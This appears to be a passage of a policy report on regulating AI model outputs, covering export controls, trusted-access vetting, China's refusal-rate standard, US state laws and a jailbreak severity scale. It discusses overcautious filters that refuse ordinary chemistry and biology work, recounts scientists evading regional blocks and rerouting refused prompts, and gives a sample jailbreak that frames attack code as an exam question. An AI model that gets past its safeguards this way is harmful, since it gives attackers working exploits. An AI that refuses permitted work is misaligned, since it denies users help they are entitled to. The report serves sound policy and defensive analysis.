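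The bill covers a foreign person who uses a controlled item over a network from somewhere other than the item's physical location, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026). A French student in Ohio who uses a model on a server in Virginia would fit that description, if the model counts as an item. But the bill's sponsors were mainly thinking of Chinese companies that rent advanced chips, and BIS would still have to write regulations saying which items it covered. The Senate had not voted by July 30, and Freshfields thought the bill had a meaningful chance of passing, perhaps as part of the annual defence bill. The Senate's own version may be narrower, as IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* criticises it for defining cloud infrastructure too tightly.

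BIS acted on rented chips without waiting for Congress. Its November 2026 rule on data centres requires a licence for the chips themselves, and Morrison Foerster notes that the requirement also applies if a data centre changes its customers after the chips arrive. This lets BIS control remote use without treating it as an export. The rule does little to control access to a model like Fable 5, which runs in the United States on computers the developer owns or rents, because customers don't need anything shipped to them.

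Legion LegalTech gave the courts a chance to settle the question when it sued in Washington on June 23. It argued that the order exceeded the government's powers and, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, that no export classification covered cloud access to a model. The company dropped the case after Anthropic restored access. Its lawyer, Diana Shutzer, said the case had been about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process", according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

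The order therefore ended without a ruling on whether it was lawful. Kessler told Congress that developers now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models if they don't cooperate. A developer that doubts the agency's authority could refuse to comply and challenge that authority in court, but would risk criminal penalties in the meantime. Most companies would probably do what Anthropic did, so the threat may work even without a very good legal argument behind it.

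Mayer Brown suggests a more orderly option, in which BIS would identify the technical features of models that concern it and publish a temporary entry on the control list. Every developer would then know whether its model was covered. The entry would still control the whole model and would not settle whether a chat with it is an export.

### Trusted access

Developers also control who gets access, usually to give some users more access than others. Under trusted access, users get a model with strict filters by default, and those whose identity and purpose the developer has checked get one with looser filters. This is a promising way to deal with false positives, because the specialists most affected by them often have an employer and a record of past work that a developer can check.

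Anthropic built its September 2026 release around controlling who gets access. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are again identical except for their safeguards. Fable 5.1 sends three kinds of work to a weaker model: penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system), exploit writing and most professional life sciences research. People who need the stronger model for such work must go through one of two programmes.

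The Cyber Verification Program, which is for defensive security work, offered certain older models with reduced cyber safeguards in September. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* announces that security teams can now apply for advanced capabilities on newer models, including Mythos 5.1. The Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic developed with the US government, gives scientists Mythos 5.1 with safeguards designed for professional research. All other safeguards stay on, so a verified virologist can ask about viruses but gets no extra help with hacking. This is sensible because studying viruses doesn't justify writing malware.

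Anthropic describes the users of both programmes as "vetted", but its September announcement doesn't explain what the vetting involves. A scientist who is turned down therefore can't tell from the announcement whether the problem was her employer, her nationality or her research.

OpenAI runs a similar programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. George Liu, who enrolled in it and applied to Anthropic's, compares the two in *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*. OpenAI has also staged the release of a whole model, GPT-5.6. On June 26, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, the company gave GPT-5.6 first to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. OpenAI staged the release at the government's request and called it a "short-term step".

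That release followed a June 2 executive order that let developers voluntarily show the government new models up to 30 days before release and work with it to choose trusted partners. After the Fable order, developers had a strong reason to volunteer.

The main schemes differ a good deal in who can use them:

| Scheme | Who gets in | What it unlocks | Who is left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 under the June 26 letter | About 100 organisations named by the government, with their foreign staff | Mythos 5 | Everyone else, including foreign members of Project Glasswing |
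| Cyber Verification Program | Vetted security teams | Looser cyber safeguards | People who can't show that their work is defensive |
| Life Sciences Verification Program | Selected US organisations | Mythos 5.1 for professional biology | Foreign laboratories and anyone without an invitation |
| First release of GPT-5.6 | Partners approved by the government | The whole model, early | The general public, for some weeks |

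The life sciences programme is the narrower of Anthropic's two. R&D World describes it as invitation-only, and in September Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, although it was working with the government to admit foreign ones. A foreign laboratory studying a local outbreak may need the model more than an American one does, but it has to use a weaker model. Even after a scheme opens up, small companies, students and independent researchers may struggle to get access because they have less paperwork to show.

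#### How much a check can help

A check on applicants makes a group of users safer only if it rejects dangerous people more often than honest ones. Suppose that on an open service, one in 10,000 people who ask a certain question about viruses means harm. These numbers are invented. If the check admits 80 per cent of honest applicants but only 4 per cent of malicious ones, the malicious share among admitted users is:

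(0.0001 × 0.04) / (0.0001 × 0.04 + 0.9999 × 0.8) ≈ 0.000005

About one in 200,000 admitted users would then be malicious, down from one in 10,000, so the developer could justify a much looser filter. But if the malicious applicants are real virologists with real jobs, the check might admit 80 per cent of them, the same rate as for honest applicants. The developer would then have turned away a fifth of its honest applicants without lowering the malicious share below one in 10,000.

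A check can still do some good in the second case. Someone who has given a real name has more to lose from misuse, and can't simply open another account after a ban. This helps against attackers who spread their questions over many accounts. But it works only if the developer or someone else notices the misuse.

It isn't always clear who will notice misuse. Anthropic is introducing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, under which companies keep their conversations on storage they control. If the system flags something, the customer's own staff review it by default. This protects trade secrets and patients' data, and an employer may well understand a scientist's project better than Anthropic does. This arrangement works badly if the employer is involved in the misuse.

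### A laboratory's own foreign staff

The June order also applied to Anthropic's foreign employees, which was especially hard to justify on safety grounds. Rozenshtein points out that controls on a model could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix it. The June 26 letter exempted Anthropic's foreign staff for Mythos 5 but did not mention them for Fable 5. For four days, a French engineer at the company apparently needed a licence to use Fable 5, whose safeguards were in dispute, but not to use Mythos 5, which had weaker safeguards.

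A technology control plan like the one Just Security recommends would be a less drastic way to control staff access to a company's internal models. It doesn't replace a licence, but it would record who can use each model and let the company restrict a few people without shutting everything down.

Such a plan would work best if it distinguished between kinds of access. An employee who can copy the weights could take the whole model, and the case for treating a transfer as an export is strongest for weights. An employee who can only chat with a finished product gets roughly what a customer gets. Access to an unreleased version without safeguards falls between the two, since its answers may include controlled information that the public version would leave out. A company could require its strictest checks for access to the weights, keep records of conversations with unsafeguarded models, and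 treat employees' ordinary use much as it treats customers' use.

The government took a similar approach to the organisations it cleared on June 26. Its approval of each employer also covered the employer's foreign staff. This avoided checking the nationalities of thousands of people, but it meant trusting each organisation to choose and supervise its own staff.

### Scientists with real credentials

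In September 2026 Anthropic published a report on misuse of its models that bears on how reliably credentials indicate good intentions. It included five case studies in biology, according to Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research*. KEYT quotes the company describing the people involved as "working scientists".

In one case from May, a scientist wanted Claude's help with a grant application for research on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe pain. WDBO reports that the proposal was for gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger properties, in this case the ability to spread and to evade the immune system. Anthropic acknowledged that such work could "certainly" lead to better vaccines and treatments, but said it could also make the virus more dangerous. In another case, a researcher outside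 the United States used Claude to study how bird flu adapts to mammals and causes severe illness.

These scientists' qualifications would not have distinguished them from colleagues with the same training and better motives. Grant applications are also among the most respectable documents scientists produce. Anthropic's suspicions came mostly from other evidence. According to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, the scientists had bypassed the company's regional access controls and disguised the purpose of their work. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* adds that the chikungunya researchers used a third-party platform that automatically sent rejected prompts to another company's model.

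The National (2026) reports that Anthropic called the institution connected with the grant "also a cause of concern" but didn't explain why. An applicant's affiliation can therefore count against them as well as for them. A developer can sensibly consider affiliation, but doing so risks rejecting honest scientists because of where they work or what their government does.

None of this proves that the scientists were making weapons. The Times reports that Anthropic withheld their names partly because it was unsure of their aims, though Engadget's headline suggests that they were making weapons. Evading a regional block is weak evidence, since a scientist in a blocked country has to evade it to use Claude for anything. The attempt to hide the purpose of the research is stronger evidence, but people may also disguise harmless work if they expect an overcautious filter to refuse it.

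Anthropic banned the accounts. It found these cases because the users behaved suspiciously, so the cases are no guide to how often a scientist who has an approved account and behaves openly misuses a model. The life sciences programme admits only selected American organisations, so it would probably have excluded this group because of where they worked. An American scientist with the same proposal and the same private intentions might have got in.

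None of the cases involved a Fable or Mythos model. The scientists were using less capable models with looser biology rules, and when Claude refused, their software tried another company's model. Restricting the best model to trusted users therefore limits the quality of help everyone else can get, but they can still get help from less capable models about as easily as before.

### Holding back the next release

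On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company would not put new frontier models on general release until it had better filters against misuse.

This reverses the choice it made in June, when it launched Fable 5 with an overly broad filter rather than wait for a more precise one. Under the new policy, the public won't get the model until the filter is ready. Biologists and programmers will see fewer false positives from a hastily built classifier, but only because they won't have access to the model until then.

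A pause on general release also makes trusted access more important. Claude Mythos 5.2 is already available only to vetted organisations, and if later models start the same way, whoever chooses those organisations will decide who gets the most capable AI during the pause. Anthropic can end the pause whenever it judges its filters good enough, without the agreement of any outside body. A laboratory still waiting for an invitation has nobody to appeal to.

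## What a workable rule could require of developers

Developers now largely decide for themselves which answers to block and how accurate their filters need to be. A legislature that wanted to take over some of these decisions could impose one of four kinds of duty, which differ mainly in what a regulator would check.

| Duty | What the regulator measures | How a developer fails |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Whether any controlled answer reached someone without a licence | One answer gets through |
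| Numerical standard | Refusal rates on test questions | The model refuses too few forbidden questions or too many harmless ones |
| Duty of process | Published plans, test results and incident reports | The developer skips a step, misstates what it did or breaks its own plan |
| Calibrated compliance | Results on a short list of subjects, and how fast the developer repairs serious flaws | The filter does badly on a listed subject, or the developer leaves a known flaw open |

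### Liability for every controlled answer

US export law may already impose the first duty, since civil liability is strict and the developer is the most plausible exporter. The regulator only has to find one controlled answer that went to a foreign user without a licence, but such answers are hard to find. Just Security points out that a foreign adversary's questions to a public model leave far less evidence for outsiders to find than a shipment or an email would. Enforcement would therefore mostly catch developers that keep good records and report what they find in them.

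No large developer could meet this duty for long. If a model receives n requests for controlled information in a year, and the filter misses a share m of them, the chance of a year without a failure is:

(1 − m)<sup>n</sup>

If a developer receives 50,000 requests for prohibited content in a year and its filter misses one in 10,000, the chance that it misses none that year is below 1 per cent. To raise that chance to 95 per cent, the developer would need a filter that misses only about one in a million. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks, and Just Security calls zero-failure compliance "likely unachievable".

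A duty that nobody can meet perfectly may still do some good. Manufacturers often have to pay for injuries from defective products even if they were careful, which gives them a reason to make safer ones. But strict liability for outputs punishes developers only for releasing controlled information, not for refusing harmless questions, so a company that refused to discuss aircraft at all would fully comply on that subject. Suppose releasing a controlled answer costs the developer $300,000 in fines, and refusing a harmless question costs it 10 cents in lost business. The developer would save money by blocking any request with more than a one in three million chance of being controlled, which would include a great deal of ordinary engineering.

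### China's refusal test

A numerical standard can limit both kinds of mistake. China has one for generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on November 1, 2025. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University has translated the final text, and CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026) describes how the test works.

The developer writes two banks of at least 500 questions each. One contains questions the model should refuse, covering 17 political and discrimination risks such as inciting separatism. The other contains questions it should answer, on subjects such as China's history, customs and political system. Testers pick at least 300 questions at random from each bank. The model passes if it refuses at least 95 per cent of the first group and no more than 5 per cent of the second.

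These rates appear in an appendix of reference methods. The main text requires only that a service refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously invite illegal or unhealthy content, and answer all others. Bit Wise explains in *China’s GenAI Content Security Standard* that the 2024 draft was a recommended standard without legal force, but that developers had to submit their question banks when applying for a licence. Developers nearly always ran the tests themselves, and the authorities then ran their own. Provincial regulators often wanted better scores than the draft required, and the technology company NetEase advised developers to show a refusal rate of at least 97 per cent.

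The limit on refusing harmless questions is the part most worth copying, because it prevents a developer from passing by blocking everything. If a regulator filled the bank of harmless questions with advanced chemistry, the limit would also protect specialists, whose higher refusal rates are hidden in an overall average. Anthropic's 2025 chemical classifiers, which blocked about a quarter of graduate-level chemistry questions, would have failed that test by a wide margin.

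However, the Chinese figures were not designed for weapons. The standard's list of 31 risks does not mention weapons of mass destruction, although a broad item such as endangering national security might cover them. Bit Wise reports that an earlier technical document told developers to pay attention to malware and to chemical and biological weapons, but that the 2024 draft dropped that instruction.

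A 95 per cent refusal rate is much too low for instructions that could be used to kill thousands of people. A model could answer 15 of the 300 forbidden questions and still pass. An attacker with a 5 per cent chance of success on each attempt would more likely than not succeed at least once in 14 attempts.

Raising the required rate would not be enough, because 300 questions can't establish a very low failure rate. A model that wrongly answers 1 per cent of forbidden questions would refuse all 300 about 5 per cent of the time. To rule out a failure rate of one in 10,000 with the same confidence, testers would need about 30,000 questions with no failures.

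A model can also have a high average refusal rate and still fail completely on one subject. Suppose a regulator builds a bank of 500 weapons questions, 20 of them about a particular nerve agent. A model that answers those 20 and refuses the rest has a refusal rate of 96 per cent, and would usually pass on a random sample of 300. A sensible test for weapons would need a separate pass mark for each subject.

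The Chinese refusal test also uses plain questions, and Bit Wise notes that the draft didn't require anyone to try jailbreaks. A test for weapons content would have to include them, along with disguised requests and requests split into harmless-looking parts. Its questions would have to stay secret, or developers could train their filters to recognise them. Even then, a good score would show only that the filter handles the attacks the testers thought of.

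### Plans, tests and incident reports

California's SB 53 requires large developers to write down how they manage catastrophic risks and then follow that plan. Like other American states, California has avoided setting error rates. Most of the law's duties, as given in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), apply to companies with over $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. These companies must publish a safety framework, assess their models against it, publish summaries of the results and report critical safety incidents. They can face a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to follow their own framework.

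The law defines catastrophic risk partly by a model's outputs. It includes a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, by giving "expert-level assistance" with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. But the developer decides what threshold makes a model that dangerous and what measures to take when a model reaches it. The law requires no filter and sets no limit on misses or false positives. A promise of "appropriate safeguards" is much harder to break than a promise to block 99 per cent of known attacks.

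SB 53 also excludes risks from information that is already public in "substantially similar form". Like the exemptions in the export rules, this leaves it unclear whether an answer that combines ten public facts into a working procedure is excluded. But SB 53 specifies, as the export rules do not, that the public source must be something other than a foundation model, the law's term for a general-purpose model. A developer therefore can't excuse an answer by showing that a competitor's chatbot gives it too.

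The reporting duty has a larger gap, because most of what SB 53 counts as a critical safety incident involves actual harm, such as a death or an injury. If a tester got complete instructions for a nerve agent from a model and nobody used them, the developer would apparently have nothing to report. The bypass of Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026 led to a worldwide shutdown, but it probably wouldn't have counted as an incident either. Developers must report incidents within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

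New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by Pozza, Scott and White, reports that lawmakers aligned some of the act's key definitions with California's but shortened the reporting deadline to 72 hours. According to the governor's memo on the amendments, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), the 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred. A developer that takes a month to decide whether one has occurred could therefore report later than California would allow.

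According to the law firm Davis Polk, both states ask developers to explain their own approach to catastrophic-risk thresholds. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* adds that the final New York law dropped a requirement for outside audits, so the regulator will depend heavily on what companies choose to tell it. But a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services has the power to write rules, and it could perhaps require developers to report serious jailbreaks before anyone gets hurt.

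The European Union comes closest to regulating outputs directly. Its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to adopt safety mitigations. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) lists the code's examples, which include filtering inputs or outputs, training a model to refuse certain requests, and limiting early access to vetted users. These are only examples, and this requirement doesn't specify which answers a filter should stop or how often it may fail.

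Process duties suit a field in which the best methods change every few months, and they are easier to defend in an American court than a ban on particular answers. But a developer can publish a plan, follow it and still release a model with a poor filter.

### A short list with stricter duties

Just Security proposes that regulators calibrate their expectations. Developers would have to meet strict requirements for the most sensitive technologies and more flexible ones for the wider range of dual-use subjects, and they would get incentives to build good internal controls. The article leaves the details to the agencies, but a law on these lines might look like this:

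| Subjects | What developers must do | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| A few weapons subjects, such as making nerve agents or enhancing dangerous pathogens | Screen every exchange, pass secret tests on each subject and repair serious jailbreaks quickly | A poor score on any one subject, or a late repair |
| Other controlled subjects, such as radar components | Keep a written plan and respond to warnings from the agency | Having no plan, or ignoring a warning |
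| Everything else | Nothing under this law | Not applicable |

Regulators could check some of this without reading users' conversations. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that officials can often write safeguard rules in terms of a model's inputs and outputs, such as a requirement to check outputs in proportion to the risk. An inspector could confirm from technical records that the filter ran on every exchange. Confirming that it made the right decision each time would be much harder, and the evidence would have to come from the secret tests.

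Developers that met the requirements would get legal protection, called a safe harbour. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a version in which a company can get reduced penalties or immunity if it finds a violation through systematic auditing, discloses it promptly and corrects it. Serious or bad-faith violations would not qualify. Companies would then no longer be worse off for searching carefully for their own mistakes. Strict liability could still apply to companies outside the safe harbour, giving them a good reason to join.

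Calibration would require the government to admit that models will sometimes give foreigners controlled information about less dangerous subjects, and that it won't punish every case. Officials who have spent their careers preventing such exports may find this hard to accept. But the present rules don't stop these exports either, and they don't show developers which failures matter most.

A published list would also be more predictable than the government's recent methods. The law firm HSF Kramer says that BIS increasingly relies on letters to individual companies, which makes its requirements volatile. Anthropic, which received such a letter in June, now wants rules "codified in strong regulation" that apply equally to all frontier developers. The company has a commercial interest in this, since it already pays for elaborate filters and some of its competitors may not, but equal treatment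 is a reasonable request.

### How serious is a jailbreak?

A law that requires developers to fix serious jailbreaks quickly needs a way to decide which ones are serious. When it restored Fable 5, Anthropic published a draft scale that it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale scores a jailbreak on four criteria: capability gain and breadth, which describe what the attacker gets, and ease of weaponisation and discoverability, which describe how soon the jailbreak could cause real-world harm.

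Suppose a model refuses to write attack code for the controllers that run a city's water pumps. A tester finds that it will write the code if she asks for an exam question with a sample answer. She tells only the developer. The scores below are invented and run from 0 to 3.

| Criterion | What it measures | The pump jailbreak | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the user gets beyond existing tools | Weaker models write code that doesn't work | 3 |
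| Breadth | How many different offensive tasks it works for | It works for one make of controller | 1 |
| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort an attack then takes | The code works on the second try | 3 |
| Discoverability | How easily others can get the technique | Only the tester and the developer know it | 0 |

The total is 7 out of 12. If somebody posts the trick on a popular forum, discoverability rises to 3 and the total to 10, so the developer has to act much faster. If a free model can write the same code for anyone who asks six months later, the capability gain falls to 0 and the total returns to 7, even though the jailbreak now gives an attacker nothing new.

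Adding up the scores is therefore misleading, and the June draft gives no formula for combining them. Multiplying the capability gain by the sum of the other three scores would be better. The pump jailbreak would then score 12 when the tester finds it, 21 when it becomes public and 0 once the free model can do the same.

Anthropic promises to begin preliminary repairs for the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks, as soon as it confirms the severity. A regulator could use the same severity scale to set deadlines for both reports and repairs, which would help fill the gap in California's law.

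Developers shouldn't be the only ones scoring, because they benefit from low scores. The June dispute over Fable 5 was largely about capability gain. With a shared scale, both sides would have known what evidence to produce, though the scale wouldn't have settled the dispute. It also wouldn't settle the legal question, because an answer can contain controlled information even if its capability gain is zero.

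### Open-weight models

All four duties are easiest to enforce against a company that runs its own model. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so users can leave out any separate filter, and no company sees their questions. If a foreign engineer gets a controlled radar design from such a model, nobody in the United States has sent the answer, so it is hard to identify an exporter.

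The export rules may not cover the download either. In 2024 the Commerce Department asked for comments on openly available models. Export Compliance Daily's *Commerce Hears Arguments Favoring and Against Export Controls on AI Models* (2024) reports that Microsoft wanted the government's definition of such models to match the "published" exemption in the EAR. Microsoft said the exemption required a model to be freely and publicly available without limitation. On this view, a company could take a whole model outside the EAR by publishing its weights without restriction.

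A rule could still apply at release. SB 53 counts making a model available for "use, modification, copying" as deploying it, so a large developer must publish its risk assessments before or when it releases weights. A stricter law could require developers to test the model with its safeguards removed, as a malicious user would run it, and to withhold the weights if the model gave too much help with a listed weapon. Controlling exports of weights might not require a new statute. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the government kept its underlying authority when it abandoned its 2025 rule on closed models. But for open models, the government would have to deal with the exemption for published technology, and probably with a free-speech challenge.

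China's standard requires providers of models that run on a user's own device to include a security module that reviews generated content, keeps logs and receives updates when the device is online. This could work for a phone assistant whose manufacturer controls the software, but a skilled user who downloads only the model's weights can leave the module out.

### Foreign models and foreign availability

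Foreign developers can offer the same knowledge without following American rules. Just Security names the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot as competitors that operate without comparable export restrictions. Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 was among the models that reproduced everything in Amazon's report on Fable 5.

Export law has a principle called foreign availability. If buyers can get a comparable item from a foreign source, an American control takes business from American sellers without denying the buyers anything. The Export Administration Regulations therefore allow the Bureau of Industry and Security to remove or change a control when comparable foreign items are available. A Just Security article argues that the government should consider foreign availability when it decides whether a model's outputs threaten national security.

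The principle is easier to apply to a machine tool than to a model's answer. BIS considers specific items one at a time, and Just Security notes that the process was not designed for models that can generate new controlled information in many categories. Officials would have to put the same questions to American and foreign models and have experts compare the answers. They would also have to decide whether an answer counts as "available" if a foreign model gives it only when jailbroken, and repeat the work for each new model.

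Announcing the result could also do harm. If BIS lifted a control because a Chinese model explains a guidance system correctly, it would confirm to everyone that the explanation is correct. Nuclear officials refuse to comment on published claims for the same reason. BIS could avoid this by lifting controls only for broad categories, but it would then also lift controls on some answers that no foreign model gives.

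### The argument for restricting content anyway

The best argument for restricting hosted models is that a restriction can save lives without stopping everyone. A few people might try to make a biological weapon if a capable assistant guided them through every difficulty. Some of them would give up if they had to find an unrestricted model, set it up and work with poorer answers. Preventing even one attack could do a great deal of good. If the list of restricted outputs is short, it would do little harm to honest users, because very few of them need production instructions for a nerve agent.

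The benefit of a restriction depends on how far the best hosted models are ahead of the alternatives. Even if two models contain the same facts, one may be much better at working out why an experiment failed. As long as the restricted model gives better help, the restriction gives software companies time to fix flaws, laboratories time to develop vaccines and governments time to negotiate similar rules with other countries. This argument is quite strong for biology, where developers believe their newest models can offer help that malicious users couldn't get elsewhere, but weak for the flaws in Amazon's report, where Fable 5 had no such lead.

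A restriction may also push dangerous users towards models that nobody monitors. A hosted service can notice a worrying series of questions, ban the account and warn the authorities, but no one can do this for a model running on a user's own computer. This risk is a good reason to combine blocking with careful investigation of the people who trigger the filter, but it doesn't justify supplying restricted instructions so that the company can watch who asks for them.

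The advantage of a restricted model will shrink as unrestricted ones improve, so a law should require regulators to review each listed subject regularly, perhaps every six months. They could remove a subject once unrestricted models gave equally good help with it. By then, protection would depend mainly on controlling materials and equipment, and on being ready for an attack.
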